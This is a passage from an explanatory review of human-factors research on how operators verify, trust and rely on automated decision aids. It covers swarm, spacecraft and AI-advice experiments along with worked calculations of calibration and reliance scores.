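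Less checking could be efficient, if the display already provided the information people would have got from the calculator, or careless, if a convincing explanation discouraged them from checking. Accuracy stayed about the same, which favours efficiency on average. But a display that replaced checking without exposing the aid's mistakes could also produce the drop in correct rejection that Bhaskara and colleagues found. Neither d′ and c nor a simple count of misuse can show whether a participant who accepted a bad plan had checked it first.

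## The swarm experiments: whether operators check the advice

An operator who accepts a bad plan may have compared it with the map and missed the mistake, or may have clicked without looking. A clearer display may help in the first case, but in the second the operator may need a reason to look at it. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they record verification, which means whether the operator checked the advice before accepting it.

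In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people used an aid that was right 87% of the time. They agreed with it on 87% of all trials but on only 71% of those where it was wrong, so they must have used some judgement of their own. But even when split by whether the advice was right, agreement rates don't measure how many people looked at the evidence before following wrong advice.

The RoboLeader researchers used decision time, which is only an indirect sign that operators checked the advice. Recording checks directly requires a task in which checking involves an observable action, such as clicking to open a sensor reading.

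### Supervising a simulated swarm

A swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate among themselves, so one person supervises the group rather than steering each robot. The supervisor can't easily follow how the group's behaviour arises, which makes verification especially important. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) had 32 people supervise a simulated swarm that was either 70% or 90% reliable, with or without transparency information.

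One of their measures was how often people accepted the swarm's advice without verifying it. Gegoff and colleagues summarise the results:

| Measure | Effect of higher reliability | Effect of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance without verification | Rose | No effect in the summary |
| Use of the advice | Correct acceptance rose, but so did misuse | Accuracy rose |
| Trust | Rose | Rose |

People working with the more reliable swarm therefore trusted it more, checked less and followed more of its wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suspected the same pattern in their own experiment but had no record of checking.

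Unverified acceptance can rise without a fall in checking. Suppose an operator checks half of all recommendations, whatever the swarm's reliability, and checks accepted and refused advice equally often. If they accept 70 out of 100 recommendations from one swarm and 90 out of 100 from another, they will accept 35 unchecked recommendations from the first and 45 from the second. Researchers can tell the two changes apart by also reporting the share of all recommendations that operators checked.

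Hussein and colleagues found that trust based on reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections, while trust based on transparency was associated with more. Both kinds were associated with more reliance and faster responses. A high trust rating could therefore come from someone who had stopped looking for mistakes or from someone who could see them more easily, and a total questionnaire score would not distinguish the two.

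Hussein and colleagues concluded that a swarm needs to be transparent for people to stay involved in its decisions, especially when it is highly reliable. This is sensible because high reliability made people worse at catching mistakes and transparency made their decisions more accurate. But transparency did not interact with reliability on any measure, so there is no evidence that it helped more when the swarm was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable. With 32 participants, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

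### When checking less is sensible

The people who checked the 90% swarm less often were not necessarily complacent, because checking takes time and effort and finds fewer mistakes when there are fewer to find. Gegoff and colleagues note that, for this reason, some theorists consider it adaptive to check a historically reliable aid less.

A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Let r be the agent's reliability, L the cost of following wrong advice, q the chance that a check exposes a mistake, and k the cost of checking. If the operator would otherwise accept the advice, and a check never leads them to refuse good advice, they should check when:

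(1 − r) × q × L > k

Suppose an operator loses 100 points for following wrong advice and 20 for each check, and every check exposes any mistake. With a 70% reliable agent, a check prevents an average loss of 30 points, so the operator should check every time. With a 90% reliable agent, it prevents an average loss of only 10, so they should never check. The misuse rate of an operator who followed this rule, meaning the share of wrong advice they accepted, would rise from 0% to 100%, even though they made the best choice in both cases.

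If a check deducted only 5 points, the operator should check both agents every time, and the same drop in checking would be a mistake. The swarm results therefore cannot show that operators were complacent without a standard for how much checking was worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the agent's reliability is constant and known to the operator. In real work, an occasional check has some extra value because it may be the only way to discover that the agent has become less reliable.

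Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that research had not demonstrated complacency in people monitoring reliable automation. They considered operators complacent only if they looked less often than an ideal operator would, and no experiment had properly defined how often that was. Missing a fault does not prove complacency, because someone watching several instruments can look at only one at a time and will miss some faults even on the best schedule.

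The best schedule is difficult to work out and depends on which losses a researcher includes. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. Unlike in the calculation above, the best way to divide attention did not depend on the automation's reliability. The researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with consistently reliable automation had monitored inefficiently. But those people became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent.

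Task design also affects whether people check advice. Pak and colleagues (2012), who studied a health decision aid, made checking take 30 seconds. A check that slow would have been impossible in the Recommender study with a 25-second limit. When checking takes this long, someone who accepts advice unchecked may simply be short of time.

Idle operators create the opposite problem. They may check advice to pass the time, as in work by Walliser and colleagues (2016), so frequent checks don't necessarily mean distrust. In the calculation, k is close to zero, and even an operator who trusts the agent completely loses almost nothing by checking. Giving everyone the same second task would make checking rates easier to compare, though the rates would still apply only to that workload.

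Higher stakes (a larger L in the calculation) also justify more checking at any level of reliability. Loft and colleagues, whose participants could check advice with a calculator, found that people checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice when a wrong choice would cost them more of their bonus. The advice was no less reliable on those missions, so caution explains the extra checking better than lower trust does.

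### How much of the evidence a person opened

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) measured how thoroughly people checked an automated aid's advice, not only whether they checked it. They tested 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which controlled conditions such as oxygen and pressure. When something broke, the aid named the fault and recommended a repair.

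The readings needed to confirm a diagnosis were hidden. A student had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading, which disappeared after 10 seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings someone would need to verify each diagnosis, and the log showed which ones the student had opened before ordering the repair. The verification score was:

relevant readings opened ÷ relevant readings needed

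A student who opened three of the five readings needed for a diagnosis would score .6, which was also the average over the first nine faults. The aid diagnosed all nine correctly, but it gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth and last fault, and 74% of the students followed it. Those students had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who caught the mistake had opened 89%. Low early scores therefore predicted, at least on average, which students were likely to accept bad advice.

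Bahner and colleagues treated a low score as complacency and cited Moray and Inagaki's approach, but their score is based on a different standard from the one Moray and Inagaki argued for. A score of 1 means that a student opened everything needed for a full check, whether or not a full check was worth the time. The best defence of this standard is that the researchers had warned the students to cross-check the aid, so a low score at least means that they had not fully followed that instruction.

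Scores between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. Two faults can have similar symptoms, and an operator may need to compare two readings to tell them apart. Someone who opened only one reading would score .5 but might know no more about which diagnosis was right than someone who opened neither.

The experiment also showed that people can check one part of an agent's work closely and neglect another. During training, half the students had seen the aid fail to raise an alarm. These students later opened more readings while the aid reported no problem (19 clicks a minute, compared with 14 for the others), but they verified its diagnoses no more thoroughly. Their doubts had what Lee and See call specificity, because they applied to one part of the aid's work rather than all of it. A single checking rate for the whole task would have hidden this difference.

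### Looking without seeing

About 20% of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every reading that could have shown it was false, so a measure based only on the log would count them as having fully checked the advice.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, investigated such cases with 88 engineering students and a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. The session ended with a false diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the program and asked what the student had looked at and how the readings compared. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened everything they needed to check it. The other five had, but four of them seemed not to have properly taken in what they saw. Reichenbach and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing, in which a person keeps checking routinely but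 stops paying attention to the results. The fifth student could report the contradictory readings but had followed the aid anyway.

Eleven people are too few to estimate how common each kind of error is. Still, nearly half of these mistakes would have looked like diligent checking in a click log, and a few questions afterwards were enough to tell them apart. Such questions alert people to what the researchers are studying, so they work best at the end of a session, where Reichenbach and colleagues put them.

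Two groups in this study worked with the aid for two hours, and one of them received a false diagnosis at the start. That group later opened 97.4% of the relevant readings when the aid was right, significantly more than the other group's 92.0%. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to accept or reject a diagnosis, so a researcher who measured only decision times would have missed the effect. Trust ratings rose and fell over the two hours, but the share of readings opened did not change significantly from one half-hour to the next, perhaps because both groups were already opening nearly all of them.

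These rates are far above the 60% in the earlier experiment, although the simulation and the score were similar. One possible reason is that Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, and who therefore knew which readings to open. Operators can score low because they lack this skill, not only because they are careless.

### Do requests for an explanation count as checking?

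In the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants could choose how much the Recommender explained. Their choices may also indicate checking, because someone who asks for the fuller display may want to verify the advice. The Recommender was right on 80% of missions, and each participant could freely choose the display on 50 of their 150 missions.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
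|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| When they chose | Before the advice appeared | At any time while the advice was on screen |
| Missions with the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| People who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| People who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

In the first experiment, participants had six seconds to look over each mission, rated its difficulty from 1 to 10, and then chose a display. The missions for which they chose the fuller display had an average difficulty rating of 5.54, compared with 3.86 for the others. In the second experiment, 63% of those who ever asked for the fuller display said they had based their choice on difficulty.

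Requests therefore seem to show when people wanted help rather than when they doubted the advice. Participants in the first experiment could not have been reacting to a suspicious recommendation, because they had not seen the recommendation yet. The second experiment is better suited to measuring verification, since a participant could read the advice, find it odd and ask for the reasoning.

Even then, requests for the fuller display are a poor measure of whether participants checked the advice. The fuller display added the Recommender's own calculation, but both displays showed everything needed to test it. A participant could have verified every recommendation from the map without ever requesting the fuller display. Someone who requested it every time could have seen the green outline around the Recommender's preferred vehicle and accepted the plan without comparing anything. In the spacecraft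 task, by contrast, students had to open readings to verify the diagnosis.

In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, some missions carried a larger penalty for a wrong choice, much as in Loft and colleagues' experiment. Loft and colleagues' participants used the calculator more when the risk was high. Tatasciore and colleagues' participants asked for the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference. If requests measured verification, they should probably have risen with risk, as calculator use did.

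People were not significantly better at telling right advice from wrong when they could request the fuller display than when they had either display throughout. Tatasciore and colleagues could not usefully compare accuracy on missions with and without a request, because people probably made requests on the harder missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway. They therefore hesitate to conclude that participants requested the fuller display too seldom. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people requested more information on 68% of trials. These people were about as accurate as those who had to step through all the information, and decided faster, so asking for less can be efficient.

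Gegoff et al. and Tatasciore et al. both suggest that future experiments use eye tracking or hide information until a participant uncovers it. Hiding the vehicles' numbers and the map conditions would give the Recommender task a log of checks like the spacecraft's. But every check would then require a click, and people who would have glanced at a visible number might not bother to open a hidden one. Researchers could estimate that effect by giving a second group the same missions with everything visible and comparing how much wrong advice each group accepted.

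## Comparing trust ratings with the automation's actual reliability

To tell whether operators trust an agent too much, researchers have to compare trust with the agent's actual reliability, because records of checking are not enough on their own. Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways of making this comparison in the 96 papers they surveyed. Most commonly, researchers tested whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Others calculated the correlation between trust and reliability. In 18 papers, researchers compared what people did with the best they could have done, which measures reliance instead of trust.

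### Trusting the better agent more

Suppose one group works with an agent that gives correct advice 60% of the time and another with an agent that does so 80% of the time. Both groups rate their trust from 0 to 100. Assume for now that the rating should equal the percentage of correct advice. If the average ratings are 85 and 95, both groups trust their agent too much, the first by 25 points and the second by 15. A researcher using the most common test would still call their trust calibrated, because the group with the better agent trusts it more. Ratings of 20 and 30 would also pass this test, although both groups would trust their agent far too little.

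Wischnewski and colleagues advise researchers to avoid this test because it cannot identify overtrust or undertrust. A failure is still informative because anyone who gives both agents the same rating must be wrong about at least one of them. A pass is much less informative, as participants in the swarm experiment passed but still followed more of the wrong advice from the more reliable swarm.

### Correlation, sensitivity and difference scores

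Other scores use the size of the ratings as well as their order. In these formulas, R is the agent's reliability as a percentage, T is the trust rating, a bar marks an average, and Σ means adding up over every level of reliability that a person experienced:

correlation = Σ(R − R̄)(T − T̄) ÷ √[Σ(R − R̄)² × Σ(T − T̄)²]

sensitivity = change in T ÷ change in R

signed difference = average of (T − R)

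absolute difference = average of |T − R|, which ignores plus and minus signs

The table applies them to four imaginary operators, who each work with an agent at three levels of reliability.

| Operator | Trust at 60%, 70% and 80% reliability | Correlation | Sensitivity | Signed difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60, 70, 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Too trusting | 85, 90, 95 | 1 | 0.5 | +20 | 20 |
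| Overreacting | 45, 70, 95 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Unresponsive | 70, 70, 70 | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

Wischnewski and colleagues prefer the correlation to the simple comparison of groups because it measures how closely trust and reliability are related. It can't detect overtrust either, because adding 20 points to all of a person's ratings, or doubling the distances between them, leaves it unchanged. Three very different operators in the table have a perfect correlation. For the too-trusting operator, the formula gives (50 + 0 + 50) ÷ √(200 × 50), which is 1. If each person experiences only two levels of reliability, their correlation can only be 1 or −1, unless they give the same rating twice.

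In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) used trust sensitivity, which is how much a person's trust changes as the automation's actual reliability changes. Wischnewski and colleagues class this score with the correlations, but the simple ratio above fits the idea better because it includes the size of the change. More sensitivity is not always better. Merritt and colleagues warned that people whose trust changes dramatically may be overreacting, and so may make poor decisions about when to rely on the automation. For example, the overreacting operator in the table loses 25 points of trust when reliability drops by 10.

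The signed difference shows whether trust is too high or too low, but opposite errors cancel out, including errors made by different people. If half a group overtrusts by 20 points and half undertrusts by 20, the average is zero. The absolute difference avoids this problem but loses the direction of the error. It can also give good scores to people who pay no attention. The unresponsive operator scores better on it than the overreacting one only because 70 happens to be in the middle of the three levels. Giving the signed difference separately for each level of reliability would show all of these patterns.

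### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In Lee and See's terms, the difference scores measure calibration, while sensitivity comes closest to measuring resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability. The unresponsive operator is perfectly calibrated when the agent is 70% reliable but has no resolution.

Wischnewski and colleagues report that in some studies people trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little. Anyone who gives every system a middling rating will make both errors, so low resolution can explain the pattern without separate causes for overtrust and undertrust.

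The IMPACT experiments used only one level of reliability, so they could not test whether a fuller display widens the gap in trust between a less reliable agent and a more reliable one. In a test with both agents, average trust might be 3.0 and 3.4 respectively with a basic display, and 2.6 and 3.8 with a fuller one. The wider gap, 1.2 instead of 0.4, would mean better resolution.

In 2022, Bobko, Hirshfield and Eloy varied both transparency and reliability, which is necessary to test whether transparency improves calibration. They used a configurable computer testbed for human-agent teams, with a crime-prevention task. People trusted the more reliable agent more, and those with high transparency felt more positive and reported a lower workload. Bobko and colleagues conclude that the results support the idea that transparency produces calibrated trust. That conclusion depends on whether high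 transparency widened the gap in trust between the more and less reliable agents. People might have noticed the difference in reliability without any explanations, and feeling more positive could raise trust in good and bad agents alike.

One overall rating cannot measure specificity because it does not separate the parts of an agent's work. If the Recommender's fuel estimates are right 95% of the time and its weather corrections 55% of the time, an operator who rates it 75 overall seems well calibrated. But if they also rate each function 75, they undertrust the fuel estimates by 20 points and overtrust the weather corrections by 20. Real users spread trust and distrust this way. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which one inaccurate system lowered people's trust in similar systems that worked independently of it.

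Lee and See also apply specificity to time, meaning that trust should change as the agent's capability changes. Trust often fails to do this after a change in reliability. In one experiment in the survey, people whose system had dropped from perfect to 80% reliability thought it less reliable than did people whose system had been at 80% throughout. A researcher who compared both groups' judgments with the current 80% would find different levels of calibration, although the first group had seen more correct advice overall.

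### The problem of units

The difference scores above assumed that a trust rating of 70 is right for an agent that is 70% reliable. Trust questionnaires give no grounds for that assumption. In the 2023 Recommender experiment, trust on a scale from 1 to 5 averaged 2.30 with 65% reliability and 3.14 with 90%. To put these averages on a scale from 0 to 1, a researcher can subtract 1 and divide by 4:

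(2.30 − 1) ÷ 4 ≈ .33

(3.14 − 1) ÷ 4 ≈ .54

These figures are .32 and .36 below the Recommender's reliability, but the apparent severe undertrust depends partly on how the ratings were converted. The calculation treats a rating of 1 as a belief that 0% of the advice is correct, 5 as 100%, and each step between them as another 25%. Nobody told the participants to use the scale that way. Someone who thinks the Recommender is right nine times in ten might reasonably choose 3 or 4 for "I trust the Recommender". Dividing the same averages by 5 would give .46 and .63 and shrink the first gap from .32 to .19, with no change in the participants' opinions.

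Sensitivity also changes with the units, from about .84 with the first conversion to .67 with the second. The finding that people trusted the more reliable version more is the only one that holds under any conversion that keeps the answers in order. This may be one reason why testing for that difference is the most popular test, even though it is the weakest.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) illustrates the problem with an experiment that measured trust in several ways. Seventy-five people studied 150 pictures and then completed 40 memory trials. On each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid on a slider. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending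 on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect. After the last trial, they filled in versions of the Jian checklist and of an eight-item questionnaire by Muir and Moray.

| Reliability | Last slider rating | Jian checklist | Muir and Moray's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

The paper gives a range of 0 to 100 only for the sliders, but the questionnaire averages appear to use it too. If so, people with the 80% reliable aid undertrusted it by about 6 points on the slider and 26 on the Jian checklist. When the researchers controlled for people's general tendency to trust machines, each extra percentage point of reliability was associated with 1.32 more points of trust on the slider, 0.77 on the checklist and 1.00 on Muir and Moray's questionnaire. If these figures were treated as sensitivity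 scores, the same people would have overreacted to changes in reliability by the slider, underreacted by the checklist and matched them exactly by the questionnaire.

The averages also obscure overtrust by some individuals. Slider ratings in the 70% group had a standard deviation of 25.7. If they were normally distributed, about three in ten people gave a rating above 70, even though the group's average seemed to show too little trust in the aid.

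Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, plan to avoid the problem by measuring trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero and equal steps. In their game, a player hands over some share of a sorting task to an agent that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, and uses a slider to rate their trust in it every 20 pieces. The share of work handed over (reliance) and the share of pieces the agent can sort (capability) are clearly measured on ratio scales. It is much less clear that a trust rating of 80 means twice as much trust as a rating of 40, however finely the slider measures.

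Wischnewski and colleagues suggest deciding what will count as overtrust before the experiment, for example by running a pretest. Researchers could show a separate group the agent's complete record of right and wrong advice and ask them to fill in the same questionnaire. If this group gave a 90% reliable Recommender an average of 3.4, an experimental average of 3.14 would look only slightly low. The pretest would let researchers compare scores from the same questionnaire, although it would not establish how much trust the agent deserves.

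### Asking people to estimate reliability

A simpler solution is to ask, "What percentage of the agent's recommendations do you think are correct?" Researchers can compare the answer directly with the agent's reliability, so an answer of 75% for an agent that is right 65% of the time is 10 points too high. They should use the agent's accuracy on the recommendations the participant actually received. An agent that is right 80% of the time on average could easily be right on only 18 of 25 recommendations, or 72%, and a participant who answered 72% would have judged those recommendations correctly.

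The disadvantage is that the question measures a belief about the agent, which is only part of trust. Two operators may both believe that an agent is right 90% of the time, but one may be willing to depend on it while the other is unwilling because a mistake would kill people. In Mayer's model, the estimate would be part of the judgement of trustworthiness that comes before trust.

In practice, people may not separate their trust in a system from their estimate of its accuracy. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment gave the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how dependable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. For every case, participants used sliders to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its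 accuracy. Ratings of trust correlated at .87 with ratings of accuracy and at .93 with ratings of trustworthiness. Participants may have trusted the predictions only as much as they thought them accurate, which would be sensible because they were not judging their own skin. Or they may have set three similar sliders to about the same place. Either way, the trust ratings added little information beyond the accuracy ratings.

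### Showing lay users a model's limits

Ventura and colleagues also tested whether a better introduction to the system would improve calibration. One group saw no examples of the system's work. A second saw examples of confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that small changes to a picture, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the output. The researchers scored calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the system's measured performance.

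The distance between a trust rating and the system's performance depends on the performance measure, and the researchers used six. Imagine 15 lesions, of which 5 are melanomas. The system flags 4 lesions, and 3 of those are melanomas. Its accuracy, the share of all lesions it classifies correctly, is 12 out of 15, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas, is 75%. Its recall, the share of melanomas it flags, is 60%, and this measure matters most to a patient worried about a missed cancer. A trust rating of 70 is too low compared with accuracy or precision, but too high compared with recall.

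People who learned about the system's limits differed significantly from those who saw no examples on three of the six calibration measures for case-by-case trust, and on four of the six for accuracy estimates. A 30-item questionnaire about trust in the whole system showed no significant difference after the researchers controlled for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI. The paper's abstract says that disclosing limits "reliably impacts" calibration in the case-by-case ratings, but its discussion calls the differences inconsistent, which fits the results better.

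Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the system performed better on some sets than on others. The set explained an average of about 31% of the variation in the calibration of case-by-case trust, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good the predictions in their set were. The scoring method could also explain the result, because it measures calibration as the distance between trust ratings and the system's performance. If everyone had rated every case 70, that distance would still have differed between sets because the performance did. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the raw trust ratings. People who tracked performance perfectly would have had a distance of zero in every set, so a large effect of the set on the distances may be a sign that participants tracked performance poorly.

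The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. But their statistical models of the change did not give dependable results, so the question remains open.

### Rating trust after every trial

A single rating at the end of a session depends partly on when the session stops. In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) proposed measuring "trust of entirety", meaning trust over a person's whole experience with the automation. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) appears to use data from the 2017 experiment. Participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones reported "danger" when they detected a threat, and were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. After practice, participants completed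 100 trials. After each trial, they rated their trust, their confidence and how reliable they thought the drones were.

Plotting the 100 trust ratings in order gives a curve. The researchers used the average area under this curve as their measure. For ratings T₁ to Tₙ at equal intervals, one way to calculate it is:

[(T₁ + T₂) ÷ 2 + (T₂ + T₃) ÷ 2 + … + (Tₙ₋₁ + Tₙ) ÷ 2] ÷ (n − 1)

With 100 trials, this is almost the same as the ordinary average of the ratings. Suppose one operator gives ratings of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 over five missions, and another gives 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60. Both finish at 60, so comparing only their final ratings would show no difference in trust. Their average areas are 40 and 80. If the agent was right 60% of the time throughout, and the rating ought to match that percentage, both operators ended up well calibrated, but the first had trusted the agent too little for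 most of the session and the second too much.

Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues found that the area under the trust curve measured trust of entirety better than the usual end-of-session questionnaire. This partly follows from their definition, since an average over the whole session ought to capture the whole session better than one answer. A researcher who wants to know whether people eventually learned how reliable an agent is should prefer the last few ratings, because the area includes ratings people gave before they could have known. The area can also hide errors. Someone whose trust climbs steadily from 20 to 100 has the same area as someone who stays at 60. Averaging the absolute difference between trust and reliability on every trial would distinguish these people, provided trust and reliability had comparable units.

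The experiment also compared two levels of transparency. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, one alarm either gave a warning or stayed silent, while the other indicated how likely a threat was. People took longer to adjust their trust to the second alarm, and a final rating could not have revealed this difference in speed. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues observed that more transparency may reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms lead people to reject the system.

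In the picture-memory experiment, a correct recommendation raised trust by between 1 and 2 points on average from one trial to the next, and a wrong one lowered it by about 4. If steps of 1.5 up and 4 down continued indefinitely, trust would rise only if the aid was right more than about 73% of the time. With a 70% reliable aid, trust would slowly fall, however accurately the person had judged the aid at the start. Real ratings must eventually level off, as they did in the drone experiment, but a questionnaire given before they level off partly measures how long the session lasted.

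The steps in trust also depended on the participants' own answers, not only on whether the aid was right. When participants had first chosen the right picture and the aid then gave wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer but 3.7 if they kept the right one, although the aid had made the same mistake. When the aid gave right advice and the final answer was correct, trust rose by 1.9 points if the participant's first choice had been wrong and 1.2 if it had been right. Yang, Schemanske and Searle consider both effects irrational. The second is easier to defend, because Lee and See define trust by how far an agent helps people reach their goals, and advice helps most when people would otherwise have made a mistake. Two people could therefore have good reason to trust equally reliable aids to different degrees.

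Frequent ratings also have drawbacks. They usually limit researchers to a single question, and asking it 100 times may prompt people to revise opinions they would otherwise have kept. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) tested a slider that people could move at any time. Participants watched a robot complete ten trials of four grasps each. One version of the robot always put objects in the right place, and the other misplaced half of them. When people moved the slider, they raised it by an average of 16.3 points for the good version and lowered it by 14.7 for the bad one. They mostly moved it on the last grasp of a trial, and the researchers suggest that they wanted to see all the evidence first. If so, a rating after every grasp would record many half-formed judgements.

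An average trust curve may also not match the trust of any one participant. Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people do a surveillance task with an automated threat detector, and sorted them into three types by how their trust changed over time. A researcher who averaged all three types might conclude that trust moved slowly towards the detector's reliability, even if some people's trust never did.

### Self-assessed calibration and simulated operators

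Some recent work asks people to judge their own calibration instead of comparing their trust with a real agent's record. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea to think of one system they had used and rate how far they agreed that their trust matched its performance and that they could tell when to trust it. Rehman did not measure the systems' performance or record which systems people had in mind, so nobody can check the answers.

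People who trusted their system more also thought their trust was better calibrated, with a correlation of .63. This is suspicious for a measure of calibration, because trust can be too high as well as too low. The respondents may mostly have chosen systems that deserved their trust. But someone who greatly overtrusts a chatbot will also believe that their trust matches its performance, and Rehman acknowledges that the figures may reflect such confidence. All the statements were positive, so a tendency to agree with everything would also have raised both scores. The survey is useful evidence about who feels well calibrated, but researchers could learn more by asking the same questions in an experiment where they know the agent's reliability.

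Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, used simulated operators instead of people. Each operator has a trust score that rises when a robot succeeds and falls when it fails. The programmer defines the score, so trust and reliability can be put on the same scale and calibration error is easy to compute. Trust was highest (73.2) in a scenario with an unreliable robot, where teams succeeded at only 33.4% of tasks. The scenario with the lowest trust (38.2) had the highest productivity.

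These results show that trust may not match performance under the rules Kalluri wrote. People might behave the same way if they follow similar rules, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Kalluri compared the model with a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments on trust in robots. The model ranked the influences on trust in nearly the same order, but only four of the eight had a strength within the range found in people. In the meta-analysis, failures reduced trust about 1.5 times as much as successes built it, whereas the simulation produced ratios between 0.07 and 0.55. Kalluri attributes the difference to the model's rules for repairing trust after a failure. If those rules restore trust too easily, they could also explain why the simulated operators trusted a robot that failed most of the time. People did the opposite in the Recommender and picture-memory experiments.

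## Comparing reliance with the best available choice

Reliance is easier than trust to compare with an agent's reliability, because researchers can measure both as a number of missions. But an operator who agrees with the agent as often as it is right can still make many mistakes. A better standard is the best choice the operator could have made, which depends on how well they could do alone and how serious each kind of mistake is.

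### When agreement matches reliability

With the high-transparency display in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants accepted 91% of the Recommender's right advice and 27% of its wrong advice. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, so their agreement rate was:

(.75 × .91) + (.25 × .27) = .75

These participants chose the worse vehicle on 13 or 14 of every 100 missions, even though their reliance would count as perfect if the goal were for agreement to match reliability.

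The match between the agreement rate and the reliability means only that misuse and disuse were equally common, at 6.75% of missions each. The agreement rate minus the reliability always equals the share of missions with misuse minus the share with disuse. If a new display halved disuse and left misuse unchanged, agreement would rise to about 78%, above the reliability, and the improvement would look like overreliance.

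Agreement also includes choices that the agent did not influence. Before the main task, participants practised choosing vehicles without the Recommender and were right about 83% of the time. Suppose an operator kept this up and ignored every recommendation. If their errors were independent of the Recommender's, they would still agree with it on about 67% of missions:

(.75 × .83) + (.25 × .17) = .665

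Some missions are probably hard for both the operator and the Recommender, so their errors may not be independent. Agreement would be 92% if all the operator's errors fell on missions that the Recommender also got wrong, and 58% if none did. An operator who didn't rely on the Recommender at all could therefore agree with it at any rate in that range.

The practice missions also give a rough idea of how much the Recommender helped. Participants chose correctly on about 82.5% of missions with the low-transparency display, no better than they had done alone during the practice missions, and on 86.5% with the high-transparency display. They would probably have improved with experience even without advice, so this comparison may overstate the Recommender's benefit.

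### Recording a judgement before the advice

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers can ask for the decision twice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, borrowed this procedure from research on how people use human advisers. The participant makes a choice, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes the choice. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the advice agrees with the first choice, because nobody can tell whom the participant relied on. Four outcomes remain:

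| First choice | Advice | Final choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

They turn these outcomes into two scores, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = wrong first choices corrected by following right advice ÷ all wrong first choices that met right advice

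RSR = right first choices kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first choices that met wrong advice

An operator who is right on 83 of 100 missions alone might work with an agent that is right on 75. Both are right on 62 missions, only the operator on 21, only the agent on 13, and neither on 4. After seeing the advice, the operator switches to the agent's plan on 8 of the 13 missions where only the agent is right and on 3 of the 21 where only the operator is right. Their RAIR is 8 ÷ 13, or .62, and their RSR is 18 ÷ 21, or .86. They finish with 88 correct choices. Their final choice matches the agent's on 77 missions, but on 66 of those they had already chosen the same plan before seeing the advice.

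Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The operator in the example meets this definition, with 88 correct choices when working with the agent, compared with 83 for the operator alone and 75 for the agent alone. Their formula compares the correct choices the person saved by resisting wrong advice (18) with those lost by resisting right advice (5). This comparison shows only that the pair outperformed the agent alone. The pair outperforms the operator alone only if the helpful switches (8) also outnumber the harmful ones (3).

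The researchers tried the scores on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but they chose reviews so that its advice was right on exactly half. Some participants saw only the advice, and others also saw the words that had influenced it.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
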